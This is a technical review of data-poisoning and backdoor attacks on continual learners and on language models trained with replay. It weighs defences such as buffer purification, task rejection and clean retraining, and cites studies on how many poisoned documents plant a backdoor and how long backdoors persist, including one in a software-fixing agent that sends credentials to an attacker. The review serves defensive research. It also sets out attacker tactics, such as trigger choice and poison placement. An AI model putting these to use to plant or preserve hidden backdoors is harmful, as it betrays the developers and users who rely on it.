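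A visible trigger would remove the advantage that the decoy depends on. According to the abstracts, the defence works whatever the trigger's shape, size and location, but they contain no such claim about its visibility. *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* argues that a visible pattern is easy to spot in a data audit, so inspection might work where the decoy doesn't. But the inspector has to check enough images. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a random sample of 100 will contain no poisoned images about 37% of the time.

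An attacker who knows about the defence is harder to defend against. The dissertation's abstract stresses that the defender needs "ZERO knowledge" of the attack, but this claim doesn't cover what the attacker may know about the defender. An attacker who knows there is a decoy can't tell what it looks like, because it is random, but can infer that a faint trigger is a poor choice. A convincing test would let the attacker choose a trigger after studying the defence.

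### Purifying the buffer

Other defences try to keep bad samples out of the buffer. Self-Purified Replay (SPR), the method in *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, holds incoming samples in a temporary buffer and moves only the ones it trusts into a purified buffer. Each time the temporary buffer fills up, the learner

1. trains an "expert" network on those samples without their labels, so that two altered copies of one image get similar features;
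2. builds a graph for each label, linking samples according to how similar their features are;
3. gives each sample a centrality score, which is high if the sample has strong links to others that are themselves well linked;
4. splits the scores into a high group and a low group, and uses each sample's probability of belonging to the high group as its probability of entering the purified buffer.

A few mislabelled samples can score well by luck, so SPR repeats the scoring on many random versions of the graph, in which weak links often disappear. When the purified buffer is full, SPR removes the samples least likely to be clean.

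Training the expert without labels should help against backdoors. False labels affect the features that herding compares but not the expert's features, so a 0 that carries the trigger but is labelled 1 should still look like a 0 to the expert and stand out among the 1s. PuriDivER, by Bang and colleagues, and the filter by Millunzi and colleagues rely on the loss instead, which may be small for images with a trigger that the network learns quickly.

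SPR's main network doesn't train on labels either. To classify images, the learner copies that network, adds a classifier and trains the copy on the purified buffer alone. The classifier therefore never trains on a false label that the filter rejects.

The filter assumes that clean samples form the largest cluster under each label. How much poison would break this assumption depends on how alike the images are. Suppose that poisoned images make up a share q of the samples labelled "1". Let a be the similarity between two clean 1s, b the similarity between two poisoned images, and x the similarity between a clean image and a poisoned one. If these values are the same for every pair, the poisoned images get the higher centrality when

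q(b − x) > (1 − q)(a − x).

With q at 1%, SPR would favour the poison and reject clean images only if b − x were 99 times as large as a − x. That could happen only if clean 1s resembled each other barely more than they resembled marked 0s. With q at a third, as in the heavier attack by Zhong and colleagues, b − x would need to be only twice as large as a − x. For example, a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and x = 0.3 would meet this condition.

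The published tests of SPR used random labelling errors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and naturally occurring errors on WebVision, a set of images from the web. None of them involved an attacker, and random errors suit the filter's assumption much better than deliberate ones. If 40% of the labels in ten equal classes are wrong at random, the images labelled "1" are 60% genuine 1s and about 4% from each of the other digits, so no mislabelled group is close to being the largest. An attacker who mislabels only 0s puts all the poisoned images into one group, and the mark they share makes that group tighter.

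SPR also checks only whether an image fits its label. The altered images in *PACOL* keep their true labels, so they may pass this check. If the attacker blurs every image in a class, as Pawlak and colleagues did, the largest cluster consists of poisoned images.

### Coresets that tolerate noise

A coreset is a small subset of the training data, chosen so that a network trained on it does nearly as well as one trained on everything. Coresets are therefore a natural way to fill a replay buffer. *Refined Coreset Selection* (2023) compared eight methods of choosing a coreset on ten permuted MNIST tasks, first with correct labels and then with 10% of the labels wrong at random. The table shows accuracy for five of the methods. LBCS is the paper's own method.

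| Method | Correct labels | 10% wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 78.1 | 65.0 | 13.1 |
| EL2N | 75.9 | 52.8 | 23.1 |
| GraNd | 77.3 | 61.8 | 15.5 |
| Probabilistic | 79.3 | 65.5 | 13.8 |
| LBCS | 79.9 | 65.9 | 14.0 |

EL2N did worst, probably because it favours samples that the network gets badly wrong, which often include mislabelled ones. LBCS had the highest accuracy in both conditions, but random selection lost the least accuracy of all eight methods, and LBCS's lead over it shrank from 1.8 points to 0.9. On these figures, the better coresets are slightly more accurate than a random buffer but no more tolerant of wrong labels. The new tasks' training data also contained errors, so the buffer can account for only part of each drop.

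*Probabilistic Bilevel Coreset Selection* (2023) reports a larger advantage, around 10% over a greedy coreset method, on continual learning tasks with 20% of examples randomly mislabelled. Again there was no attacker, and an advantage over a greedy method is not directly comparable with one over random selection.

A backdoor could make a good coreset method keep poisoned samples. Bilevel selection trains a network on a candidate coreset (the inner problem) and adjusts the coreset until that network has a low loss on the full data (the outer problem). A randomly mislabelled image does not help the network predict other errors, so keeping it does little to lower the loss. But one or two marked 0s labelled "1" may teach the network the rule behind every other poisoned sample, which would lower the loss on all of them. If 1% of the data is poisoned and each poisoned sample has a loss of 5, learning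 the rule lowers the average loss by up to 0.05. The method cannot distinguish the attacker's rule from a legitimate one, so whether it selects a poisoned sample depends on how much a clean sample in its place would lower the loss.

A filter that removes enough random label noise can also leave enough backdoor samples to do harm. If 10% of labels are wrong at random and a filter removes nine tenths of them, about 1% remain, which would do little harm to most networks. If 1% of a task's samples carry a backdoor and the filter removes the same share, 0.1% remain. Zhong and colleagues found that learners were still vulnerable at that rate.

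A filter is more likely to keep every poisoned sample out of a small buffer. If five poisoned samples reach the filter and it catches each with a probability of 90%, there is a 59% chance that it catches all five. Even with a clean buffer, the network may already have learned the backdoor from the task's own data, unless the filter runs before any training on labels, as SPR's does.

### Rejecting a whole task

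Pawlak and colleagues' learner accepts or rejects each task as a whole. It saves its weights before training on a task and tests for poison afterwards. If the test is positive, the learner restores the saved weights and skips the task.

Checking accuracy on held-out data isn't enough, because the defender usually takes those data from the new task, and if that task is poisoned, the held-out data are probably poisoned too. In experiments, networks trained on distorted images scored reasonably well on held-out distorted images and much worse on clean ones.

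The proposed test measures how much training changes the network's internal responses. The defender runs the task's data through the network before and after training, averages each layer's responses over the samples, and measures how much each layer's average changed. The running total of these changes, from the first layer to the last, forms a rising line. Poisoned tasks tend to produce a steeper line, so the defender flags a task if the line's angle exceeds a threshold. Pawlak and colleagues call the changes task vectors, a term that normally refers to differences between weights, but their algorithm computes them from responses.

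To set the threshold, the defender uses one early task that they assume is clean, trains on it several times with different random seeds, and chooses a value from the resulting range of angles. The next table shows the results for four thresholds on CIFAR-100 tasks of ten classes.

| Cut-off | Clean tasks wrongly flagged | Caught, all classes distorted | Caught, half the classes distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
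| Highest clean angle | 2.2% | 80% | 60% |
| 90th percentile | 2.2% | 85% | 70% |
| Highest angle minus interquartile range | 8.9% | 95% | 70% |
| 75th percentile | 20% | 95% | 80% |

Attacks on half the classes are harder to detect, and the earlier LwF results showed that they can also do more damage to other tasks.

Pawlak and colleagues describe their test set as 92% clean and 8% poisoned, which they consider realistic. But the published percentages fit a set of 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, or 31% poisoned, so the overall accuracies of up to 93.8% don't describe the realistic case. At the rates in the table, if eight of 100 tasks were half-distorted, the 90th-percentile cut-off would catch five or six of them and wrongly reject two clean tasks. The third cut-off would catch the same number and wrongly reject eight. In class-incremental learning, the model never learns the classes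 in a wrongly rejected task.

The test would probably miss a backdoor that poisons only a small share of a task's samples. It averages responses over all the samples, so if 1% of them carry a trigger, they move the average by only a hundredth of the distance between the responses to triggered and clean images. The attacks in this evaluation distorted at least half of the task's classes.

The attacker in the digits example also poisons the first task, where the test is weakest. Because that task sets the threshold, later poisoned tasks may look normal by comparison. Pawlak and colleagues reply that a defender controls the first task more closely than any other. That seems fair for a company that starts with its own data, but less so for one that collects all its data from outside.

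The procedure was designed for learners without exemplars, and replay-based learners need an extra step. If the defender restores the weights but leaves the rejected task's samples in the buffer, training on the next task would bring the poison back. The saved state therefore has to include the buffer, or the generator if there is one.

*Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes attacks that manipulate one task to disrupt learning of the next, and tests them on learners with exemplars, including iCaRL and DER. A check made right after the poisoned task would have to detect the manipulation before the damage appears.

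### What no weight penalty can prevent

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask which attacks any weight penalty can withstand. Their learner minimises

L_t(w) + ½ ‖w − w_{t−1}‖²_H

where L_t is the loss on task t, w_{t−1} is the previous weights, and the matrix H sets how strongly the penalty resists change in each direction. The defender chooses H for every task. Their attacker wants to raise the model's overall error, not to plant a backdoor.

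Attacks can be sorted by three properties. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total, and infrequent if that number stays below a fixed limit. An attack is unbounded if the amount of poison per attacked task may grow at least as fast as the number of tasks. It is shifted if the poison pushes the data in some direction on average, and unshifted if the poison only adds noise that averages out.

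| Attack | Can the learner's error be guaranteed to shrink to zero? |
|---|---|
| Frequent and shifted | No |
| Frequent, unshifted and unbounded | No |
| Infrequent | Yes, by checking tasks against each other |
| Frequent, unshifted and bounded | Yes, and well-chosen penalties speed it up |

The proof of the first result needs only one weight. Its correct value is w\*, and the data for task t suggest the value w\* plus some noise plus the attacker's change η_t. The penalty makes the learner keep a share c_t of its old error:

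w_t − w\* = c_t(w_{t−1} − w\*) + (1 − c_t)(noise + η_t).

Suppose the attacker adds the same amount Δ to every task. After T tasks, the expected error is

Δ + (c₁ · c₂ · … · c_T)(w₀ − w\* − Δ).

If the product of the shares shrinks to zero, the error ends at Δ. Otherwise, the learner never fully corrects its starting error, even without an attack. The defender can't avoid both outcomes, because a penalty strong enough to limit the attacker's influence also limits how far the learner can correct its own error.

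For unshifted attacks, the final weight is a weighted average of the estimates from each task. Averaging over T tasks reduces the variance of independent noise by at most a factor of T, so the error never disappears if the variance of the attacker's noise grows as fast as T.

The first argument also applies to replay. A replay learner that kept every sample from every task and averaged them all would still end at w\* + Δ, because the old samples contain the same error as the new ones.

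Replay does better when some tasks are clean. Suppose the attacker shifts only 10% of the tasks. This still counts as frequent, although the proof uses an attacker who poisons every task. The average of the stored values is then off by 0.1Δ, which can be as large as the attacker likes. If the ordinary noise follows a bell curve, the median is off by about 0.14 standard deviations of that noise however large Δ becomes, though this error doesn't shrink to zero. A learner that keeps only its current weight has no old values from which to take a median. An image classifier has no such simple median either, so the example shows a possible advantage of stored data rather than a finished defence.

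### Checking each task against the last

Hu and Duan propose task-to-task verification for infrequent attacks. A large change in the weights may mean that the current task is poisoned, or that it is clean and correcting damage from earlier poison. Their score combines the last two weight changes to cancel the effect of everything before them.

In the one-weight example, the score is the distance between the values that the two latest tasks suggest. It is large if only one of them is poisoned. The learner flags a score well above the recent average and discards both updates, since it can't tell which task caused it. If the attacker shifts both tasks by the same amount, the score is zero, so the method relies on catching the change from clean to poisoned data.

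Hu and Duan prove that the error then shrinks at a rate of K²/(δT), where K is the number of poisoned tasks, T is the total number of tasks and δ is the accepted probability of a false alarm. This bound halves if the sequence is twice as long and quadruples if there are twice as many poisoned tasks. The proof covers linear models whose tasks all share the same correct weights, and attackers who change only the training answers.

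It also requires every direction in the data to appear in a fixed share of the tasks. A backdoor can violate this condition. If only poisoned images contain the mark, clean tasks provide no information about the weight attached to it, as with RPS-Net's classifier. The backdoor could then work even if the error on clean data is low.

The experiments split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks each and poisoned ten at random. On CIFAR-100, the learner trained only one layer added to a large pre-trained network. On CIFAR-10, it trained a small network from scratch. The check flagged every attack on both datasets, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of an unattacked learner. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so its 100 tasks must share them, and discarding a task does little harm because later tasks contain the same classes. In class-incremental learning, discarding two tasks would permanently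 lose their classes.

For a network with p weights, the full method stores about 3p² numbers, or about three trillion for a million weights. Hu and Duan suggest approximations that reduce this to a multiple of p.

When almost every task contains some poison, rejecting poisoned tasks would leave almost nothing to learn from. One defence against frequent, bounded and unshifted attacks instead adjusts the penalty. The attacker does best by concentrating noise in the directions where the model is most sensitive, so the defender strengthens the penalty there. In a simplified linear case, this replaces a bound set by the single worst direction with one that spreads the damage over several directions. The adjusted penalty also made learning faster under attack on CIFAR-100. A learner that relies on exemplars alone has no direct counterpart to this penalty.

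Hu and Duan leave the theory of replay to future work but include iCaRL in their experiments. It was more accurate than EWC under infrequent attacks but much less accurate than the penalty-based learners under frequent ones. They credit its accuracy under infrequent attacks to clean exemplars, which keep the model from drifting while it trains on a poisoned task. They attribute its lower accuracy under frequent attacks to the lack of a penalty, which makes it more sensitive to well-aimed noise.

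The buffer could also explain the failure. With ten poisoned tasks in 100, most exemplars are clean. Under frequent attacks, many exemplars come from poisoned tasks, and iCaRL would train on that noise repeatedly. The comparison can't separate the two explanations, partly because the frequent attacks were tailored to each learner, so iCaRL and EWC received different poison. Giving iCaRL clean exemplars under the same frequent attack would show how much of the damage the buffer causes.

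Task-to-task verification would need a new score to work with replay, because the present one is built from the penalty matrices. Discarding two updates would also require deleting both tasks' exemplars. However, comparing neighbouring tasks may be easier with replay, because the learner still has real samples from the previous task.

### Repairing a poisoned learner

Exact replay makes stored poison easier to remove when the defender discovers it late, because each exemplar is a separate file. If the learner recorded where each exemplar came from, the defender can find and delete everything from a bad source. As with RPS-Net, though, deletion doesn't undo the effect the poison has already had on the weights.

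Restoring old weights removes that too, but the defender loses more training with every task learned since those weights were saved. Suppose the attacker poisoned the first of five tasks and the defender finds out after the fifth. The last clean weights are the untrained ones, and only the exemplars remain from the five tasks' data. The defender can delete the poisoned exemplars and train a new network on the rest, as GDumb does after every task.

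Results from Pawlak and colleagues without an attack show roughly how much accuracy a defender would lose by using GDumb. With 2,000 exemplars, GDumb reached an overall accuracy of 66.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.1% for plain replay, which keeps its weights from task to task. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 20.4% and 47.4%, and a defender might well prefer a weakened backdoor to losing more than half of the model's accuracy.

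SPR would take less work to repair. Its main network never trains on labels, and SPR builds each new classifier from the purified buffer, so deleting a poisoned exemplar keeps its false label out of the next classifier. The main network would still have learned features from the marked images, but it would not have learned to link the mark with "1".

Without distillation, correcting the label of a marked 0 may help more than deleting the image, because the network then trains on an example that has both the mark and the right label. Clean replay contains no such example. In RPS-Net, distilling the old network's answers would work against the correction, as the earlier calculation showed. Even without distillation, a handful of corrected images might teach the network only about those images.

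A defender cannot delete individual poisoned examples from a generator, because it does not store them as separate records. If each task has its own generator, the defender can discard the poisoned one but loses replay for that task. With a single generator, the defender has to retrain, and the original data no longer exist. The defender can restore an earlier generator and lose everything it learned since, or filter the current generator's images and train a new one on those that pass. The new generator copies whatever the filter missed and adds new copying errors. Kang and colleagues tried an outlier filter on generated images, but it did not restore accuracy.

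When a saved classifier labels the replayed images, replacing the generator with a clean one stops the replay of marked 0s but leaves the classifier's backdoor in place. If the defender replaces the classifier instead, the poisoned generator's images could help remove the backdoor, because the clean classifier would label marked 0s as "0". However, the defender may not have a trustworthy classifier for the old classes. In conditional replay, the false label comes from the generator, so a clean classifier would learn the backdoor again.

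The defender should store the marked exemplars outside the training data rather than delete them, whichever repair he chooses. They may be his only examples of the trigger, and without them he can't test whether the repaired network still outputs "1" when the trigger is present.

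## Replay in language model training

A large language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It trains first on a large amount of web text (pretraining) and then on instructions paired with good answers (fine-tuning). Developers often train a finished model further, such as on computer code or a new language, and each round is a new task. Language models forget earlier tasks much as image classifiers do. Unlike a classifier, a language model can generate text, so a developer who no longer has the old data can use the model to generate substitute examples.

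### Old text and old instructions

The simpler form of replay mixes stored pretraining text or old instruction data into the new training data, usually in small amounts. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) tests replay with 1% of each earlier task's data. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) adds 500 old examples to 5,000 new ones, or 9% of the total. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that a 10% share is enough to retain much of what a model learned in pretraining. *MSSR* (2026) uses a buffer of 1,024 samples for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and varies how many of those samples go into each batch.

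Developers may want to use replay even if they aren't worried about forgetting. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that mixing in generic web text during fine-tuning also improved results on the new task. For instruction following, the gain was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much new data, but for code it was equivalent to only 1.09 times as much.

A poisoned text contains both the trigger and the attacker's chosen continuation, so replaying stored text brings back both intact, just as a replay buffer brings back a marked image with its false label. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (Khadangi, 2026) describes a learner that keeps raw chunks of text and replays them more heavily when it measures more forgetting. Poison that caused forgetting could therefore increase its own replay, though Khadangi did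 not test this.

### Rehearsal examples written by the model

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, replace most of the stored data with examples that the model writes. After each task, their method

1. shows the original base model two examples of the task and asks it to write a new one, repeating this with different pairs;
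2. has the latest model, which has learned the task, rewrite the answers;
3. groups the results by similarity and keeps those nearest the centre of each group.

Self-synthesized rehearsal was tested on Llama-2-7b using sequences of five language tasks, with 2,000 training examples per task. The model's answers were scored by their overlap with reference answers. The average final score was 52.2 with self-synthesized rehearsal, 50.3 with 10% of the real data stored, 49.7 with 1% stored, and 19.0 with no rehearsal. Training on all the tasks together gave 53.1.

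The method still needs some real examples to show the base model, and these experiments used 20 per task, or 1% of the task's data. If 1% of the task is poisoned, the chance that at least one of the 20 contains the trigger is about 18%, the same as for a random quota of 20 images. The base model hasn't trained on the poisoned task, so it is unlikely to write the trigger unless one of those examples contains it.

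The latest model, like the saved classifier in marginal replay, should give the attacker's answer only if the trigger survives. An attack that relies on losing the trigger, like Kang and colleagues', would therefore probably fail. The selection step may also discard poisoned examples that look unusual, unless they are numerous enough to form their own group. These are inferences from the design, since Huang and colleagues used only clean data.

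Other methods need no real examples. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reconstructs a model's instruction data from the model itself and mixes it with new data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) freeze a copy of the model before each new task and sample text from it without a prompt. This eliminated forgetting in a small model that learned four kinds of arithmetic and sorting problem in turn.

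Marek and colleagues also tried a one-billion-parameter Llama model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Given only the beginning-of-text token, the model generated passages resembling its pretraining data. They then taught it a hardware description language while penalising changes in its next-token probabilities on those passages. The model kept almost all its accuracy on tests of science and general knowledge.

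Samples generated without a prompt will contain a rare trigger only by chance. When the trigger is absent, the penalty should do little to preserve the backdoor, as with distillation on clean images. Poison from the instruction data might be especially rare in these samples, because the samples resemble pretraining text.

The two methods also differ in how often they copy old data. Huang and colleagues write the examples for each task once and reuse them. In the arithmetic experiment, each new model supplied examples of all the earlier tasks, so a trigger would go through repeated copying, as it does with a single image generator.

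### How few poisoned documents are enough

There seems to be no published test of a poisoned replay set in a language model, whether the examples are stored or written by the model itself. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that poison a model without using replay.

In the largest of these studies, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

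For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text, so a small replay set would contain very few of them. Suppose a developer trains this model on another 10 billion tokens, 10% of which are randomly sampled from the original 260 billion. That sample of 1 billion tokens would contain about one poisoned document on average.

The model in this example already has the backdoor, and the study did not measure how many documents it takes to maintain one. One document might therefore be enough, even though 100 failed to plant a backdoor. The study also counted separate documents, whereas a replay buffer may show the model the same document many times.

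Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. If 90 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a replay buffer holding a random 1% of the data keeps about one of them, and a buffer holding 10% keeps about nine.

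Replay may make poisoned samples more effective by spreading them over time. In further pretraining experiments, attacks required more poisoned samples to succeed when many arrived in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of successive updates containing poison matters as well as the number of samples. If so, a few poisoned examples replayed in many separate batches could have more effect than their number would lead one to expect.

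### Poison at the start and poison throughout

Another of their experiments comes close to comparing training with and without replay. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They put the poisoned examples at the start of the data, at the end or in random positions.

The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were placed at random in the training data. When they came at the start, the attack was mostly ineffective by the end of training, and 100,000 clean examples brought its success rate close to zero however much poison the model had seen. Without replay, a continual learner sees poison from the first task only at the start. Replaying stored examples would bring some of it back later, which would make the sequence more like random placement.

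Random placement only partly resembles replay. It spread the whole set of poisoned examples through the data, whereas a replay buffer would repeat a small part of that set. The last poisoned examples also came near the end of training, leaving little clean data after them to weaken the backdoor.

One result from Souly and colleagues suggests that a backdoor may need fewer poisoned examples to survive than to be learned. With only 20 poisoned examples, the attack worked when they came at the start of fine-tuning but failed when they came at the end. The researchers infer that ordinary fine-tuning made the backdoor harder to plant but did not completely remove one that was already there, and they have no good explanation for this. A replay buffer with a handful of poisoned examples might therefore preserve an existing backdoor, but testing that would require putting those examples in the later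 data.

### What clean training leaves behind

Backdoors also weakened during clean pretraining, but more slowly. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model until the German trigger worked almost every time, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. How quickly the success rate fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches.

Training against the behaviour itself worked much faster, and the examples did not need to include the trigger. For the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models, training on 100 German questions with English answers reduced the attack success rate to below 30%. Similar training brought the rate close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

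This defence has no close parallel in the digits example, where a defender cannot simply train the classifier to avoid answering "1" because it must still label genuine 1s correctly. A language model never has to write gibberish or comply with harmful requests, so a defender can discourage both without knowing the trigger. Replaying clean refusals might therefore weaken a backdoor that replaying clean digits would leave intact.

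Earlier results on whether backdoors survive this kind of training are mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, a 2024 study by Zhang and others found that backdoors that made models produce gibberish lasted through later fine-tuning, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and others found in the same year that backdoors could survive standard safety training, particularly in larger models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad.

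*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent measurements on models that fix software by running commands. A comment hidden in the code made the backdoored models send a file of credentials to an attacker. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean records of solved problems, before using reinforcement learning to reward it for solving new ones. The table gives the attack success rate for the ordinary backdoor at each stage.

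| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each rate comes from 100 triggered tests, so a one-point change represents a single test. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. The amount that survives is uncertain, because in an earlier run with a different data split, the backdoor still had a 40% success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning.

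When Zhan and colleagues continued fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model, another 3,100 updates on the same clean data lowered the rate only from 20% to 17%. From a point near the end of that run, 800 more updates on the same data left the rate at 16%, while 3,100 updates on new data lowered it to 2%. The comparison is uneven because the run on new data was longer and its data came from failed attempts to fix software. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that repeating the same clean exemplars would remove a backdoor as well as fresh data would.

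None of these runs included old data, so they show what remains without replay. If a developer added poisoned examples to the clean data, the rates would probably fall more slowly, but how much more slowly is unknown.

### Stored answers and the old model's predictions

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how strongly a small replay set can steer a language model, although their set was clean. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. In every task they replayed the same 500 examples, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers.

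They compared training the model on the stored answers in these examples with distillation, in which the model learned to match the original model's predictions for each token of those answers. The next table shows how Mistral changed from the original model, in percentage points averaged over three task orders.

| Replay method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
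| Stored answers | −51.1 | +53.4 |
| Distillation | −5.4 | +5.1 |

The 500 stored answers made up less than a tenth of the data but greatly changed the model's behaviour. Llama showed the same difference between the methods. If all the stored answers were poisoned, they might have just as much influence, but the experiment doesn't show what a few poisoned answers would do among hundreds of clean ones.

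Distillation mostly preserved the original model's behaviour, good or bad. If that model is clean, its predictions would counteract training on a poisoned answer, at least at the start, where the model would normally refuse. If it already has the backdoor, distillation on a triggered request would help preserve the backdoor.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's filter similarly depended on the original model. They kept a harmful request only if the original model refused it, but they trained on the answer stored in the data set. If the original model were clean, a harmful request containing a trigger would pass the filter even if its stored answer were harmful. If the original model were backdoored, it would comply with the request, and the filter would remove that request. Checking the stored answers as well would catch harmful ones that pass the filter.

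### Traits passed on through filtered text

A defender might filter a model's self-written examples by deleting any that contain a trigger or a harmful answer. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, suggests that this may not always be enough. A teacher model with a particular trait, such as an obsession with cats, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed everything except the numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student model on what remained. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's favourite, although the training data never mentioned animals.

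Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. Self-generated replay meets this condition because the examples come from an earlier version of the model being trained.

Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), with 10,000 number sequences per data set. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less memory by freezing its weights and training small additions to them. The effect was strongest when these additions were of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

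The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction given to a model before a conversation. A Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training with Qwen's default prompt on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them in up to 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt, but in no more than 13.1% with an empty one. A developer who always uses the same prompt would unintentionally match the training and testing prompts in this way.

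Huang and colleagues' rehearsal method also uses LoRA, but it adds trainable weights only to the parts of the network that control attention between tokens. Nief and colleagues traced most of the subliminal learning effect to other layers, which Huang's method leaves frozen, so their finding gives little reason to expect the effect with that method. Marek and colleagues' penalty gives the new model the old one's full next-token probabilities, which contain more information than sampled text, so it might pass on more of a hidden trait. Neither Huang's study nor Marek's tested whether hidden traits pass to the new model.

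Subliminal learning also differs from replay in what the student has to learn. The student in these experiments started without the trait and acquired a general preference. In replay, the new model starts with the old model's backdoor, so the generated text would only need to keep later training from erasing it. But number sequences that pass on a preference for cats may not pass on a backdoor, which is a response to a particular trigger.

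An experimenter could test whether filtered rehearsal text helps preserve a backdoor by fine-tuning a backdoored model on a clean new task, along with rehearsal examples the model wrote itself. Every example containing the trigger or the attacker's answer would be removed first. A second run would fine-tune the same backdoored model with examples written by a clean version of it. If the backdoor lasted longer in the first run, something in the filtered text must have helped preserve it.
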